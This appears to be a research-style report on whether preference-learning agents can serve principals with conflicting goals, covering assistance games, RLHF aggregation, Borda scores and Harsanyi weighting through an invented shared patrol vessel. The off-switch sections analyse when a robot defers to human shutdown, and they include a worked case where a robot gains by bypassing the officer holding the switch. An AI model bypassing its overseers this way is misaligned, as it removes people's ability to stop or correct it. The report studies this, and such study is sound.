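# Can a preference-learning agent serve principals whose goals directly conflict?

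## What it means for one agent to serve opposed principals

A preference-learning agent is an AI system that infers what people want from their choices, demonstrations or feedback, and acts on what it infers. Its principals are the people, organisations or states it acts for. Designers have agents infer goals because people are bad at writing their goals down. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum robot that is rewarded each time it cleans up dirt, and so does best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again.

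Most work on preference-learning agents assumes a single principal. But a patrol ship shared by a coalition, or a software system owned by several states, has many principals. They may divide into blocs, with the members of each bloc sharing goals that oppose those of another. It is hard to judge whether one agent can serve both blocs without first understanding why serving a single principal works as well as it does.

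### One human who knows the goal

The usual model of that case is the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter, θ, that determines how good each outcome is for the human. The human knows θ. The robot starts with only a probability distribution over possible values of θ, updates it as it watches the human act, and chooses its actions accordingly.

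In their example, a human wants office supplies. The human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The human slightly prefers staples, with a weight of 0.51 against 0.49 for paperclips, so making two staples would be best if the robot's response didn't matter. But a robot that sees two staples will infer a strong preference for them and make 90 more, worth 45.9 to this human, whereas 50 of each would be worth 50. So the human makes one of each, giving up 0.02 of reward to gain 4.1 from the robot's better guess. The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without either being told to.

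The same structure gives the robot a reason to accept correction. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues let the robot carry out a plan at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the plan and wait so that the human can stop it. In an example with invented numbers, the robot believes a plan has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 30% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 1 on average. Waiting is worth 7, because a rational human allows the plan if it is good and stops it if it is bad. The robot therefore gains by leaving the off switch alone, even though it thinks the plan is probably good.

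This result requires the robot to be unsure what the human wants and the human to be reasonably good at choosing it. With the numbers above, waiting stays the better choice until the human misjudges about 46% of the time. If the robot were certain that the plan was worth 10, any chance of human error would make it act without asking. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model where the human sends the robot a signal about preferences. When the human has limited rationality, the robot leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

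The one-human game is still hard because of communication and calculation, even though the two players always want the same thing. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) describes a block-building task with two possible target shapes. If the robot treats the human as an expert working alone and initially gives the wrong shape a probability above two-thirds, it will finish the wrong shape whichever block the human places next. A robot that treats the same moves as deliberate hints avoids this mistake. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning methods for a repeated version of the game. Their guarantee approaches about 63% of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger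 share, under a standard assumption about computation.

### Several humans who want different things

If one person wants paperclips and another wants staples, the robot can still make 90 of one kind or 50 of each, but it no longer has a single preference parameter θ to learn.

In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) named this situation. In a multi-principal assistance game, one robot serves N humans, each with a private reward function. The designer picks a social welfare function that combines the N rewards into one number, such as their sum or the reward of whoever does worst. The robot maximises that number while still unsure of the humans' rewards. Because each human maximises only their own reward, rather than the robot's objective, the game is not fully cooperative.

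Teaching is the first thing to suffer when principals' goals conflict. In the one-human game, the human adjusts a demonstration to give the robot a more useful understanding of their goals. With two humans, each has a reason to distort their demonstrations in their own favour, for instance by acting as if they cared more about staples than they do. Gibbard's theorem, a result from voting theory, implies that it is very hard to design a system that removes this incentive.

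The argument for deference weakens too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the addition of a second human to future work, but their model suggests that the robot could then have reason to bypass the off switch. Suppose a plan is certain to give bloc B 3 units and equally likely to give bloc A 1 unit or take 1 away, and that only A's officer holds the off switch. The officer stops the plan whenever A would lose. A robot that maximises the sum expects 3 from acting at once and 2 from waiting for the officer's decision, so it does better by bypassing the officer. This happens even though the officer is perfectly rational, because the officer acts only for A while the robot maximises the total for both blocs.

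Most importantly, having opposed principals limits what preference learning can achieve. With one principal, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put it, misalignment comes entirely from the robot's ignorance of the right reward function, which we could program in if we could state it. Better preference learning reduces that ignorance, but a robot with two opposed principals would still have to decide which one to favor even if it knew both reward functions exactly.

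Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that current language-model agents inherit the one-principal assumption from their training. The usual data format has one "user" role, so developers who want a model to serve several people typically paste everyone's messages into that role with names attached. Yang and colleagues define the agent's task as choosing the action with the highest weighted sum of the users' utilities, subject to rules about authority and privacy, where an outsider must supply the weights. They warn that without an explicit rule for settling conflicts, a model may favour whoever writes most assertively or appears most often.

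### How opposed the goals are

Utility is a number that represents how good an outcome is for a principal, on a scale where the principal prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. The scale has no natural zero or unit. Doubling all of A's utilities describes the same preferences but doubles A's weight in any sum. Kenneth Arrow, who founded modern social choice theory, thought for related reasons that adding one person's utility to another's made no sense, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) recounts. Anyone who builds an agent that adds its principals' utilities takes a position, knowingly or not, on whether such sums make sense.

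In the invented example used from here on, blocs A and B share one patrol vessel commanded by a single preference-learning agent. On each voyage the agent can escort A's convoy, worth 1 to A and 0 to B; escort B's convoy, worth 0 to A and 1 to B; or run a joint patrol along both routes, worth *c* to each. For simplicity, assume that the two blocs' units are comparable.

If *c* were 1, a joint patrol would give each bloc everything it wanted, so the blocs would have different tastes but no conflict. They conflict when *c* is below 1, and the kind of conflict depends on how the joint patrol compares with a coin toss between the two escorts, which gives each bloc 0.5 on average.

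| Value of *c* | Joint patrol against the coin toss | Kind of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Better for both blocs | Partial conflict |
| 0.5 | Equal for both blocs | Strict opposition |
| 0.4 | Worse for both blocs | A poor compromise |

A policy is Pareto optimal when no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for another. At *c* = 0.6 the coin toss fails this standard, because both blocs would rather have the joint patrol. At *c* = 0.4 the joint patrol fails it. Always escorting A's convoy passes in every row of the table, and so does always escorting B's. Pareto optimality rules out waste, then, and is silent about fairness. (Harsanyi's theorem ties it closely to weighted sums of utility.)

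Two blocs are strictly opposed when every gain to one is an equal loss to the other, after some rescaling of their utilities, since the units are arbitrary. In *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou proved that if two players may randomise, and every change of strategies that helps one hurts the other, the game is a zero-sum game with one player's payoffs rescaled or shifted. The essay *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer* plots each outcome as a point, with one player's utility on each axis, and shows that in a purely adversarial game all the points fall on one downward-sloping line. The vessel's joint patrol sits on the line between the two escorts at *c* = 0.5, above it at 0.6 and below it at 0.4.

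The same essay warns against confusing resources with utilities, which is easy to do with the vessel. Every hour it spends at A's side is an hour away from B's, so its hours at sea are zero-sum. But the goals themselves are not strictly opposed at *c* = 0.6.

Strict opposition may be uncommon. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points to a standard taxonomy of games in which the vast majority involve either common interests or mixed motives, not pure conflict. This is weak evidence, because a count of possible games is a poor guide to how often each kind occurs between real states. Still, blocs that agreed to share a vessel presumably had some common purpose, since they would have little reason to own it jointly if every gain for one were a loss for the other.

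### Stalemate, capture and incoherence

A shared agent can fail its principals in three ways, which can look alike to someone who only watches it act. Rerunning the agent with altered inputs is one way to tell them apart.

Stalemate means that the agent does nothing, or keeps to the status quo, because no action is acceptable to all blocs. For example, an agent might prefer one mission to another only if no bloc strictly prefers the reverse. If A ranks its own escort first, the joint patrol second and B's escort last, and B ranks them the other way round, the agent cannot place any mission above another. An idle vessel alone does not prove stalemate. Similarly, Carpenter and Moss (2014) point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that a government agency's rule may never change because of capture by an industry, inertia, a system with many vetoes, or broad public support. Stalemate can be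 tested by withdrawing one bloc's objection and running the agent again, since if the vessel then sails, the objection was keeping it in port.

Capture means that the agent in effect serves one bloc at the expense of the others, who have not agreed to it. A tally of who benefits is misleading evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss require much more before they call a regulator captured: a defensible account of the public interest, a shift away from it towards the industry, and intentional action by the industry that plausibly caused the shift. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point with Zelig, a committee member who adopts the opinions of whoever sits nearest. When a committee of three decides by majority vote, Zelig is always on the winning side without having any control over the result.

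The requirement of intent seems too strict for a shared agent, since a bloc could capture a language model by accident, just by sending more messages. The requirement of a cause should stay, and it is easier to meet with software than with a ministry because a tester can change A's preferences while holding B's fixed, then do the reverse. If the vessel's missions change with A's preferences but not with B's, A controls the vessel. Whether this is capture depends on what the blocs signed, since a treaty that gives A command for the season makes that control legitimate.

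An agent is incoherent if its behaviour fits no stable goal and depends on irrelevant details. An observer can test for this by keeping every bloc's preferences fixed and varying only things that should not matter, such as whose request arrives first or how a clerk groups the options. The economist Charles Plott formalised a version of this idea as path independence, which requires that splitting the options into batches, choosing from each batch and then choosing among the winners gives the same result however the options are split. Varied choices alone don't prove incoherence, because an agent that tosses a coin or follows a rota will also escort different convoys on different days. Reordering the requests changes the pattern of an incoherent agent's choices, but not the pattern produced by a coin or a rota.

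### What the outcome should depend on

This report tests the hypothesis that whether the agent fails in one of these ways or reaches a workable compromise depends on how opposed the goals are, the rule for combining them, and what each bloc can do independently of the agent.

The vessel example illustrates the first two. At *c* = 0.6, an agent that maximises the sum of utilities and an agent that maximises the lower of the two both choose the joint patrol. At *c* = 0.4, they choose differently. The sum is 1 for either escort and 0.8 for the joint patrol, so the first agent chooses an escort, using a tie-break to decide which one. The second agent, if it judges missions one at a time, chooses the joint patrol, although both blocs would have preferred a coin toss between the two escorts.

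The third is missing from the payoffs so far, which don't cover a vessel that stays in port. How much a bloc loses when the vessel is idle depends on whether the bloc has ships of its own. If both blocs need the escort badly, they share an interest in avoiding deadlock even at *c* = 0.5, where they agree about nothing else. If only A can protect its own convoy, then only A can safely wait. Outside options may also affect honesty. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in a second paper titled *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, showed that when the humans earn a large enough share of their reward through their own actions, rather than through the robot's, they lose more than they gain by misleading the robot.

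## Learning one reward from opposed principals

Standard preference-learning methods treat contradictions in the data as one person's mistakes. If an officer sends a ship along the northern route nine times and the southern route once, the learner infers that the officer prefers north and once made an odd choice. If the contradictions come from two blocs, each perfectly consistent, the same calculation still produces a single reward function, which may match nobody's preferences even when every principal is honest.

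### Averaging the demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to goals: it takes a record of what someone did and looks for a reward function that would explain it. In the maximum-entropy version, each possible course of action τ has a list of features φ(τ), such as the hours spent beside each convoy. Its reward is a weighted sum of those features, ω·φ(τ). The learner assumes that a person picks a course at random, with better courses exponentially more likely:

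P(τ) = exp(ω·φ(τ)) / Z(ω)

Here Z(ω) is the sum of exp(ω·φ(τ)) over all courses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The learner searches for the weights ω that maximize the probability of the demonstrations it saw.

Fickinger and colleagues derived what this method does when N people each supply one demonstration and the learner pools them. The logarithm of the probability of all N demonstrations is

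Σᵢ ω·φ(τᵢ) − N log Z(ω)

The slope of log Z(ω) is the average of the features under the learner's own model, E[φ(τ)], so the whole expression has slope Σᵢ φ(τᵢ) − N·E[φ(τ)]. The expression is concave and peaks where this slope is zero:

E[φ(τ)] = (1/N) Σᵢ φ(τᵢ)

The learned behaviour therefore has, on average, the same features as the pooled demonstrations. Fickinger and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this gives a good policy when each demonstrator acts on a slightly different version of the same reward, but that result does not cover demonstrators split into opposed blocs.

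In the shared patrol vessel example, the features are the shares of the voyage that the vessel spends beside A's convoy and beside B's. A's officers demonstrate A's escort, (1, 0), and an equal number of B's officers demonstrate B's escort, (0, 1). To match the average, (0.5, 0.5), the learner gives equal weight to time beside either convoy. A's escort, B's escort and the joint patrol then have the same reward, and the learned policy runs each a third of the time, although nobody demonstrated the joint patrol.

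Each bloc gets (1 + *c*)/3 from this policy. At *c* = 0.6 that is 0.53, but both blocs would prefer a joint patrol on every voyage, which would give each of them 0.6. At *c* = 0.4 it is 0.47, and both would prefer a coin toss between the escorts, which would give each of them 0.5.

If A's officers supply 51% of the demonstrations, the learned policy barely changes. It escorts A about 34% of the time and B about 32%. But in the experiment in their first paper, Fickinger and colleagues had the robot maximise the learned reward rather than imitate the noisy policy. Time beside A's convoy earns slightly more learned reward than time beside B's, so a vessel that maximised that reward would escort A on every voyage.

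### What favourites leave out

The officers' demonstrations would be the same whatever the value of *c*, because people demonstrate what they like best. Fickinger and colleagues illustrate the problem with two humans and three actions. The first human values the actions at (0.6, 0.4, 0) and the second at (0, 0.4, 0.6). The middle action has the highest total, 0.8 against 0.6 for either of the others, yet neither human would ever choose it. (This is the vessel at *c* = 2/3, rescaled so that each principal's payoffs add up to 1.)

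The robot can't solve this by always assuming that a good compromise exists. Two humans with values (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0.9) would give the same demonstrations, but their combined value for the middle action is only 0.2, compared with 0.9 for either favourite.

In their first paper, Fickinger and colleagues measured regret, the welfare lost over time compared with always taking the best action. In their model, the robot sees which action a human picks but not how much that action is worth to them. It watches for a while and then commits to one action. With one perfectly rational human, regret is zero, since every choice the robot sees is the best one. With several humans, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds for some preferences. In the 0.6 and 0.4 example, each round spent on someone's favourite loses 0.2 units of total reward, or 200 units over 1,000 rounds. Watching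 for longer wouldn't help, because the humans would keep making the same choices.

The proposed remedy gets people to reveal more than their favourite action. The robot carries out a human's choice only the first time that human makes it, which gives the human a reason to move on to a second choice and then a third. An action earns 1 point for each first choice, half a point for each second choice and a third of a point for each third choice. Half the time, the robot picks an action with probability proportional to its points. Otherwise, it picks uniformly at random. With M actions, the ratio of the best possible welfare to the expected welfare grows no faster than √(M log M).

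That worst-case guarantee is of little use to the vessel. Under these rules, the vessel would run the joint patrol on about 30% of voyages whether *c* was 0.9 or 0.1, because a ranking contains no more information about *c* than a favourite does.

### From comparisons to Borda scores

Developers of language models mostly collect comparisons rather than demonstrations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers and pick the better one. The developers then fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score, and tune the language model towards high-scoring answers. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of preferring option y to option z depends only on the gap between their scores:

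P(y beats z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Each comparison adds the following penalty to the training loss, which is large when the loser has the higher score:

log(1 + exp(−(r(winner) − r(loser))))

If y is chosen over z 51% of the time, the choices could come from one hesitant person who is nearly indifferent, or from two resolute blocs, with 51% of principals always wanting y and 49% always wanting z. The loss is the same in both cases, and minimizing it amounts to taking a majority vote.

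Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof of which election it is. They assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model free to give each option any score. An option's Borda score is its average win rate: the chance that a random principal prefers it to a randomly drawn rival z. If D(y) is the chance of drawing y for a comparison, the slope of the loss with respect to r(y) is

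D(y) × (average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) − Borda(y))

At the optimum this is zero, so the win rate that the model predicts for y equals its actual win rate. The learner has therefore matched an average, as it does with pooled demonstrations. The predicted win rate is the average of σ(t − r(z)) over z, evaluated at t = r(y). This function of t is the same for every option and always rises with t, so one option gets a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

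Halpern and colleagues trace the equation behind the proof to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied the result to RLHF with people who disagree. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, showed that the result also covers direct preference optimisation, a popular method that tunes the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

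Real reward models cannot set each option's score freely, as the proof assumes they can, because all their scores depend on shared parameters. This can make their rankings worse than the Borda rule's, which never scores an option below one that everyone likes less. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem showing that, for some populations, a reward model that is linear in a fixed set of features does this.

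### When one bloc has 51%

With three missions, the Borda rule gives a mission 2 points when a principal ranks it first, 1 when second and 0 when third, then averages the points over all principals. Each bloc ranks its own escort first, the joint patrol second and the other bloc's escort last.

| Mission | Equal blocs | A has 51% | A has 51%, plus a near-copy of B's escort |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's escort | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.53 |
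| Joint patrol | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.51 |
| B's escort | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.98 |
| Near-copy | – | – | 0.98 |

If A has 51% of the principals, an agent that picks the highest-scoring option escorts A's convoy every time, which is capture unless B has agreed to majority rule. If two in every hundred principals moved from A to B, it would escort B's every time. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that, with two options, RLHF puts all the probability on the majority's choice, however small the majority. So does Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative that doesn't use a single score.

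These scores don't depend on *c*. At *c* = 0.9, the joint patrol would give every principal 0.9, while A's escort gives an average of 0.51. The joint patrol still scores lower, at 1.00 compared with 1.02.

A tuned language model doesn't have to go all the way, however. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to this example gives scores of about 0.027, 0 and −0.027, which are almost flat. Tuning then maximises the average score minus a penalty for drifting away from the pretrained model, and the best policy has the form

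π(y) ∝ π_base(y) × exp(β r(y))

where π_base is the pretrained model's probability of choosing y and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. If the pretrained model chooses evenly among the three missions, β = 10 gives A's escort 43% of voyages and B's 25%. At β = 100, A's escort gets 93%. So a light touch in tuning can soften the flip, although someone has to choose β, and in doing so decides how much a two-point majority is worth.

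Halpern and colleagues note that developers commonly replace split answers with the majority's answer before training, on the theory that the minority's answers are noise. A 51–49 comparison then enters the data as if it were unanimous, so the learned reward flips more sharply when the majority changes.

When the blocs are exactly equal, all three scores tie. The factor exp(β r(y)) is then the same for every mission, so the tuned policy equals the pretrained one at any β. If the pretrained model chooses A's escort 70% of the time, perhaps because A's convoys appear more often in its training text, it will still do so after any amount of balanced feedback. A's preferences have no more effect on this rate than B's do, although an observer might think A had captured the model.

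All of this assumes that principals always pick the mission they prefer, but inconsistent choices help. Suppose that *c* = 0.6 and each principal sometimes picks the mission it likes less, following the Bradley–Terry model with a sharpness η that multiplies every utility gap. At η = 5, a member of A picks the joint patrol over A's escort in 12% of comparisons, but picks B's escort over the joint patrol in only 5%. These choices are more common when the utility gap is smaller, so they carry information about *c*. The joint patrol now scores 1.07 and beats A's escort, which scores 0.98. At η = 20, such choices nearly vanish and A's escort wins again. Ministries that answer from an agreed position are probably closer to the η = 20 case.

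*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) bounds a method's distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. Halpern and colleagues restate the result for utilities between 0 and 1, with η measuring how decisive the principals are. Without a drift penalty, the distortion of RLHF is at least about η when η is large, and at most proportional to η². Any method that uses one comparison per person has a distortion of at least about η/2, which Nash learning achieves. Learning from comparisons can therefore lose more welfare when the principals are more decisive.

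### Adding a near-copy

The last column of the table adds a second version of B's escort that leaves port ten minutes later. Everyone ranks it just below the original. There are now four options, so the scale runs from 3 to 0. Every principal, including A's members, prefers B's escort to its copy, so B's escort gains a point and reaches 1.98. A's escort gains a point only from A's members and reaches 1.53. The minority's mission now wins, although nobody has changed how they rank the original three options.

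The choice is incoherent in the sense that it depends on how a clerk lists the options. If the clerk listed a second version of A's escort, the vessel would go back to A.

The example works only if everyone agrees that the copy is slightly worse. If principals tossed a coin between the two versions, A's escort would score 1.53, the joint patrol 1.51 and B's escort 1.48, and A would keep the vessel. But Shirali and colleagues show that the mix of options can matter even with noisy choices. They consider two equally common types of user, who value three responses at (6, 1, 4) and (3, 9, 4). The second response has the highest average, 5. It also ranks first after training if the third response makes up 2% of the options people compare. At 4%, the first response ranks first instead, because it beats the third more often (57% of the time, against 52% for the second). This happens even with infinite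 data.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that adding a near-copy of an existing option can substantially change the scores that standard reward learning produces. They also ran a small test in which a language model wrote descriptions of Paris and simulated three types of annotators, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Descriptions about romance got the highest average reward at first, but descriptions about art did after the researchers added near-copies to the dataset. They caution that the test doesn't show how common the problem is in practice. Near-copies do arise naturally, however, because a language model's answers to one question tend to express a few ideas in many wordings.

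One solution is to weight each option by how much of the space of possible options lies closer to it than to any other. Near-copies then share a single weight. In a test, this kept the rewards roughly the same with and without the copies.

The guarantee requires that the blocs agree on how similar two options are and that people choose almost at random between near-copies. Opposed blocs may not meet these conditions. A might regard an escort by one ship and an escort by two as the same mission, while B regards them as quite different. The vessel example fails the second condition because everyone prefers the original escort to its copy, and B's escort still comes first even if the two share a single weight. If a vessel has only a handful of missions, the blocs may find it simpler to agree on the list in advance.

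### An even split looks like indifference

When the blocs are equal in size, every comparison between two missions splits 50–50, just as it would if no principal cared which mission the vessel ran. Halpern and colleagues stress that one comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from one that is evenly divided and feels strongly, which is a serious problem for a coalition.

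Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even with unlimited comparisons, no deterministic method that uses only anonymous choices can always rank options by average utility. Procaccia and colleagues showed that the error in the learned rewards can be arbitrarily large with just two people and two options. This happens because choice probabilities barely change as a strong preference gets stronger. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who values y 5 units above z picks y 99.3% of the time, and someone who values it 50 units higher picks it almost always. The larger gap hardly changes the data but greatly changes the average utility.

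The resulting errors can favor either the majority or a minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about grants for poorer students. The minority who need the grants care far more, but RLHF trains the chatbot to mention grants less. Shirali and colleagues describe the opposite error, in a case where a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium length. Long and short summaries have the highest average reward, but the Borda rule ranks medium first.

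Shirali and colleagues found similar behaviour in real survey answers. The Pew Research Center had asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The researchers treated the four answers as options and the respondents' political leanings as types, then estimated each group's rewards. The Borda rule gave the top rank to an answer that was only the second or third choice of each group, while the average reward was highest for "not at all likely". A modest change in how often each option appeared in comparisons also changed the Borda winner.

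It isn't obvious that a system should take into account how strongly people hold their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that giving extra weight to people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. A bloc may reasonably prefer a rule that counts everyone equally to one that gives fanatics more weight. But a designer who uses pooled comparisons has already chosen the first kind of rule, perhaps without knowing it.

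Collecting more information from each person helps. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover how preferences are distributed across the population. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue for comparing three options at a time in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. Making the reward model more expressive is a less reliable remedy. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) show in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that richer features reduce one kind of error but expose more disagreements that no single score can fit.

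### Learning a spread of opinion

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model should stop pretending there is one score. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the model's input, such as who is answering. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each option a range of possible utilities. In one version the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the model predicts that option a beats option b with probability

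Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide curve marks an option on which hidden context matters. A summary figure, r², gives the share of the variation in utility that the visible features explain, so a low r² is a warning that something is missing.

One test used a public dataset in which some people had judged chatbot answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. When each answer's score was modelled as a bell curve, r² was 0.89 for a model trained on the helpfulness judgements alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone and 0.53 for the two combined. It fell for the combined data even though the dataset didn't record which standard each person had used.

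The researchers also used the ranges to choose more cautiously, judging each answer by the bottom 1% of its range. They tested this on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. A version of their method with a more flexible range scored it higher 32% of the time when using the average, but only 13% when using the bottom 1%. This version judged helpfulness with 66% accuracy either way, close to the ordinary model's 68%.

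With equal blocs and only three missions, the method would detect little in the vessel's case, because every comparison splits evenly and bell curves with equal means fit that perfectly at any width. A fourth option would help, such as a short patrol that both blocs value at 0.2. When *c* is 0.6, everyone prefers the joint patrol to the short one, but only half prefer A's escort to the short one. No single score for A's escort could tie with both patrols, so the model would have to give it a wide range.

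Even then, the model learns a separate range for each mission. It doesn't learn that the principals who like A's escort are the same ones who dislike B's, so it can't distinguish two blocs from a crowd with unrelated disagreements. It would also count carelessness as hidden context. Kim and colleagues show that pooled comparisons don't fully determine each group's size, but narrow the possibilities enough for a method that shares outcomes roughly in proportion to group size.

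After detecting a split, the agent could judge each mission by the bottom of its range. This amounts to maximising the lower of the two blocs' utilities, so the vessel would run the joint patrol even at *c* = 0.1. This cautious rule suits the chatbot because its developers want harmlessness to override helpfulness, but when the principals are two states, the same rule gives any group with more than 1% of the principals something close to a veto.

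### When the agent knows who belongs to which bloc

States that share a vessel are rarely anonymous, so the agent can avoid much of this trouble by recording which bloc gave each answer and fitting a separate reward model for each bloc. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) compared a single reward model with separate ones, using 60 simulated raters in three equal groups with conflicting tastes. The single model agreed with the raters' choices 46.9% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. The separate models, fitted to groups that the method inferred from the data, agreed 67.9% of the time. The simulation was small, and the researchers scored answers without training a language model on them, but it shows that a pooled score can bear little relation to anyone's preferences.

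For chatbots, modeling each user's preferences separately nearly solves the problem. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that adapts to differences between individual users, so two people who disagree can get different answers. This doesn't help principals who want the same vessel to go in different directions, because it can follow only one course at a time.

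Training a single policy directly on labelled comparisons is also difficult. Shirali and colleagues looked for a training loss that would reliably lead to the policy with the highest average reward, given feedback from every type of user on every comparison. The loss they found uses only the comparisons on which all types agree, and they proved that no such loss can use the rest. Blocs A and B rank the three missions in exactly opposite orders. If their members always choose according to their bloc's ranking, the blocs never agree on a comparison, and the method has no data to learn from. Shirali and colleagues conclude that separate reward models are the way to use all the data, though they require more training and storage.

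Separate reward models give the agent one set of scores for A and another for B. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats the preferences of different groups as separate objectives and looks for policies that are Pareto optimal. Under that standard, the agent must still choose between A's escort and B's.

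## Maximising a weighted sum of opposed goals

Suppose the agent has separate, accurate utilities for A and B. It could obtain them by asking questions about risk. For instance, it could offer A's officers a choice between a guaranteed joint patrol and a lottery between A's escort and B's. If they are indifferent when the lottery gives A's escort a 60% chance, then *c* is 0.6 for A.

The economist Harsanyi (1977), in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, defended measuring utility by the risks people choose to take. If someone pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000, winning must matter at least a thousand times as much to them as losing the $5. Critics, including the philosopher John Rawls, objected that such choices only show people's attitudes to gambling. Harsanyi replied that people take large risks for things they care about intensely, and that intense desires deserve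 priority.

### Why Pareto optimality leads to weights

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, which he proved in 1955, has four conditions:

- Each principal ranks risky prospects by expected utility.
- The agent's own ranking also follows expected utility theory.
- If a prospect is at least as good as another for every principal, the agent ranks it at least as high, and strictly higher if some principal prefers it.
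- The principals share the same beliefs about what each policy will lead to.

Harsanyi left the condition about beliefs unstated. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, showed that the result fails without it, because the weights then have to change as evidence comes in. When all four conditions hold, the agent must rank prospects by a weighted sum of the principals' utilities:

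W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ, with every weight above zero

The vessel shows why the agent has to add. Let *c* be 0.6, and suppose that staying in port is worth 0 to both blocs. Now compare two lotteries. One gives a 50% chance of the joint patrol and a 50% chance of staying in port. The other gives a 30% chance of A's escort, a 30% chance of B's escort and a 40% chance of staying in port. Both lotteries are worth 0.3 to each bloc, so the agent must be indifferent between them too. If W is the agent's own score and staying in port scores 0, then

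0.5 × W(joint patrol) = 0.3 × W(A's escort) + 0.3 × W(B's escort)

Doubling both sides shows that the joint patrol's score is 0.6 times the agent's score for one escort plus 0.6 times its score for the other. The 0.6s are the blocs' utilities, and the escort scores are the weights. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) builds a full two-person proof from a similar comparison. Because the weights are the agent's own scores, Harsanyi proved that a consistent agent has weights, but not what they should be.

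Critch and Russell also explain the link geometrically. Each policy is a point, with A's expected utility on one axis and B's on the other. Because the agent can randomise between policies, the points fill a polygon with no dents. The Pareto optimal policies lie along its upper-right edge. At any point on that edge, a straight line can touch the polygon without cutting through it, and the line's slope gives weights for which that policy has the highest weighted sum. So any Pareto optimal policy maximises some weighted sum, even if the blocs reached it by bargaining.

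Conversely, if both weights are above zero, any choice that maximises the sum is Pareto optimal. If B's weight were zero, an agent choosing between two missions that A values equally might pick the one that is worse for B.

### All or nothing under strict opposition

Under strict opposition, we can rescale the utilities so that B gets 1 − u whenever A gets u. With a weight of w on A and 1 − w on B, the agent maximises

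w·u + (1 − w)(1 − u) = (1 − w) + (2w − 1)·u

If w is above 0.5, the score rises with u, so the agent gives A everything. If w is below 0.5, the agent gives B everything. At exactly 0.5, the score is 0.5 whatever the agent does.

A weight of 0.51 therefore produces the same voyages as a weight of 0.99. If A paid 70% of the vessel's costs and the treaty gave it 70% of the weight, A would get 100% of the escorts. The pooled learner made a similar switch when A had 51% of the principals, but here the agent switches even though it has exact information about each bloc's preferences.

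Every option here is Pareto optimal, so the choice depends entirely on the weights, and the blocs will disagree about the weights for the same reason they disagree about the missions.

Equal weights don't produce a unique choice either, because always escorting A, always escorting B, tossing a coin and running the joint patrol all tie. Many people would think the coin toss fairer than always escorting A, but a weighted sum can't reflect this, since a lottery's score is the average of its outcomes' scores. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that some critics reject the axiom behind this, independence, under which adding the same chance of a third prospect to two others never changes which is better. An agent that keeps the axiom can still toss a coin when missions tie, but the designer has to add that rule separately.

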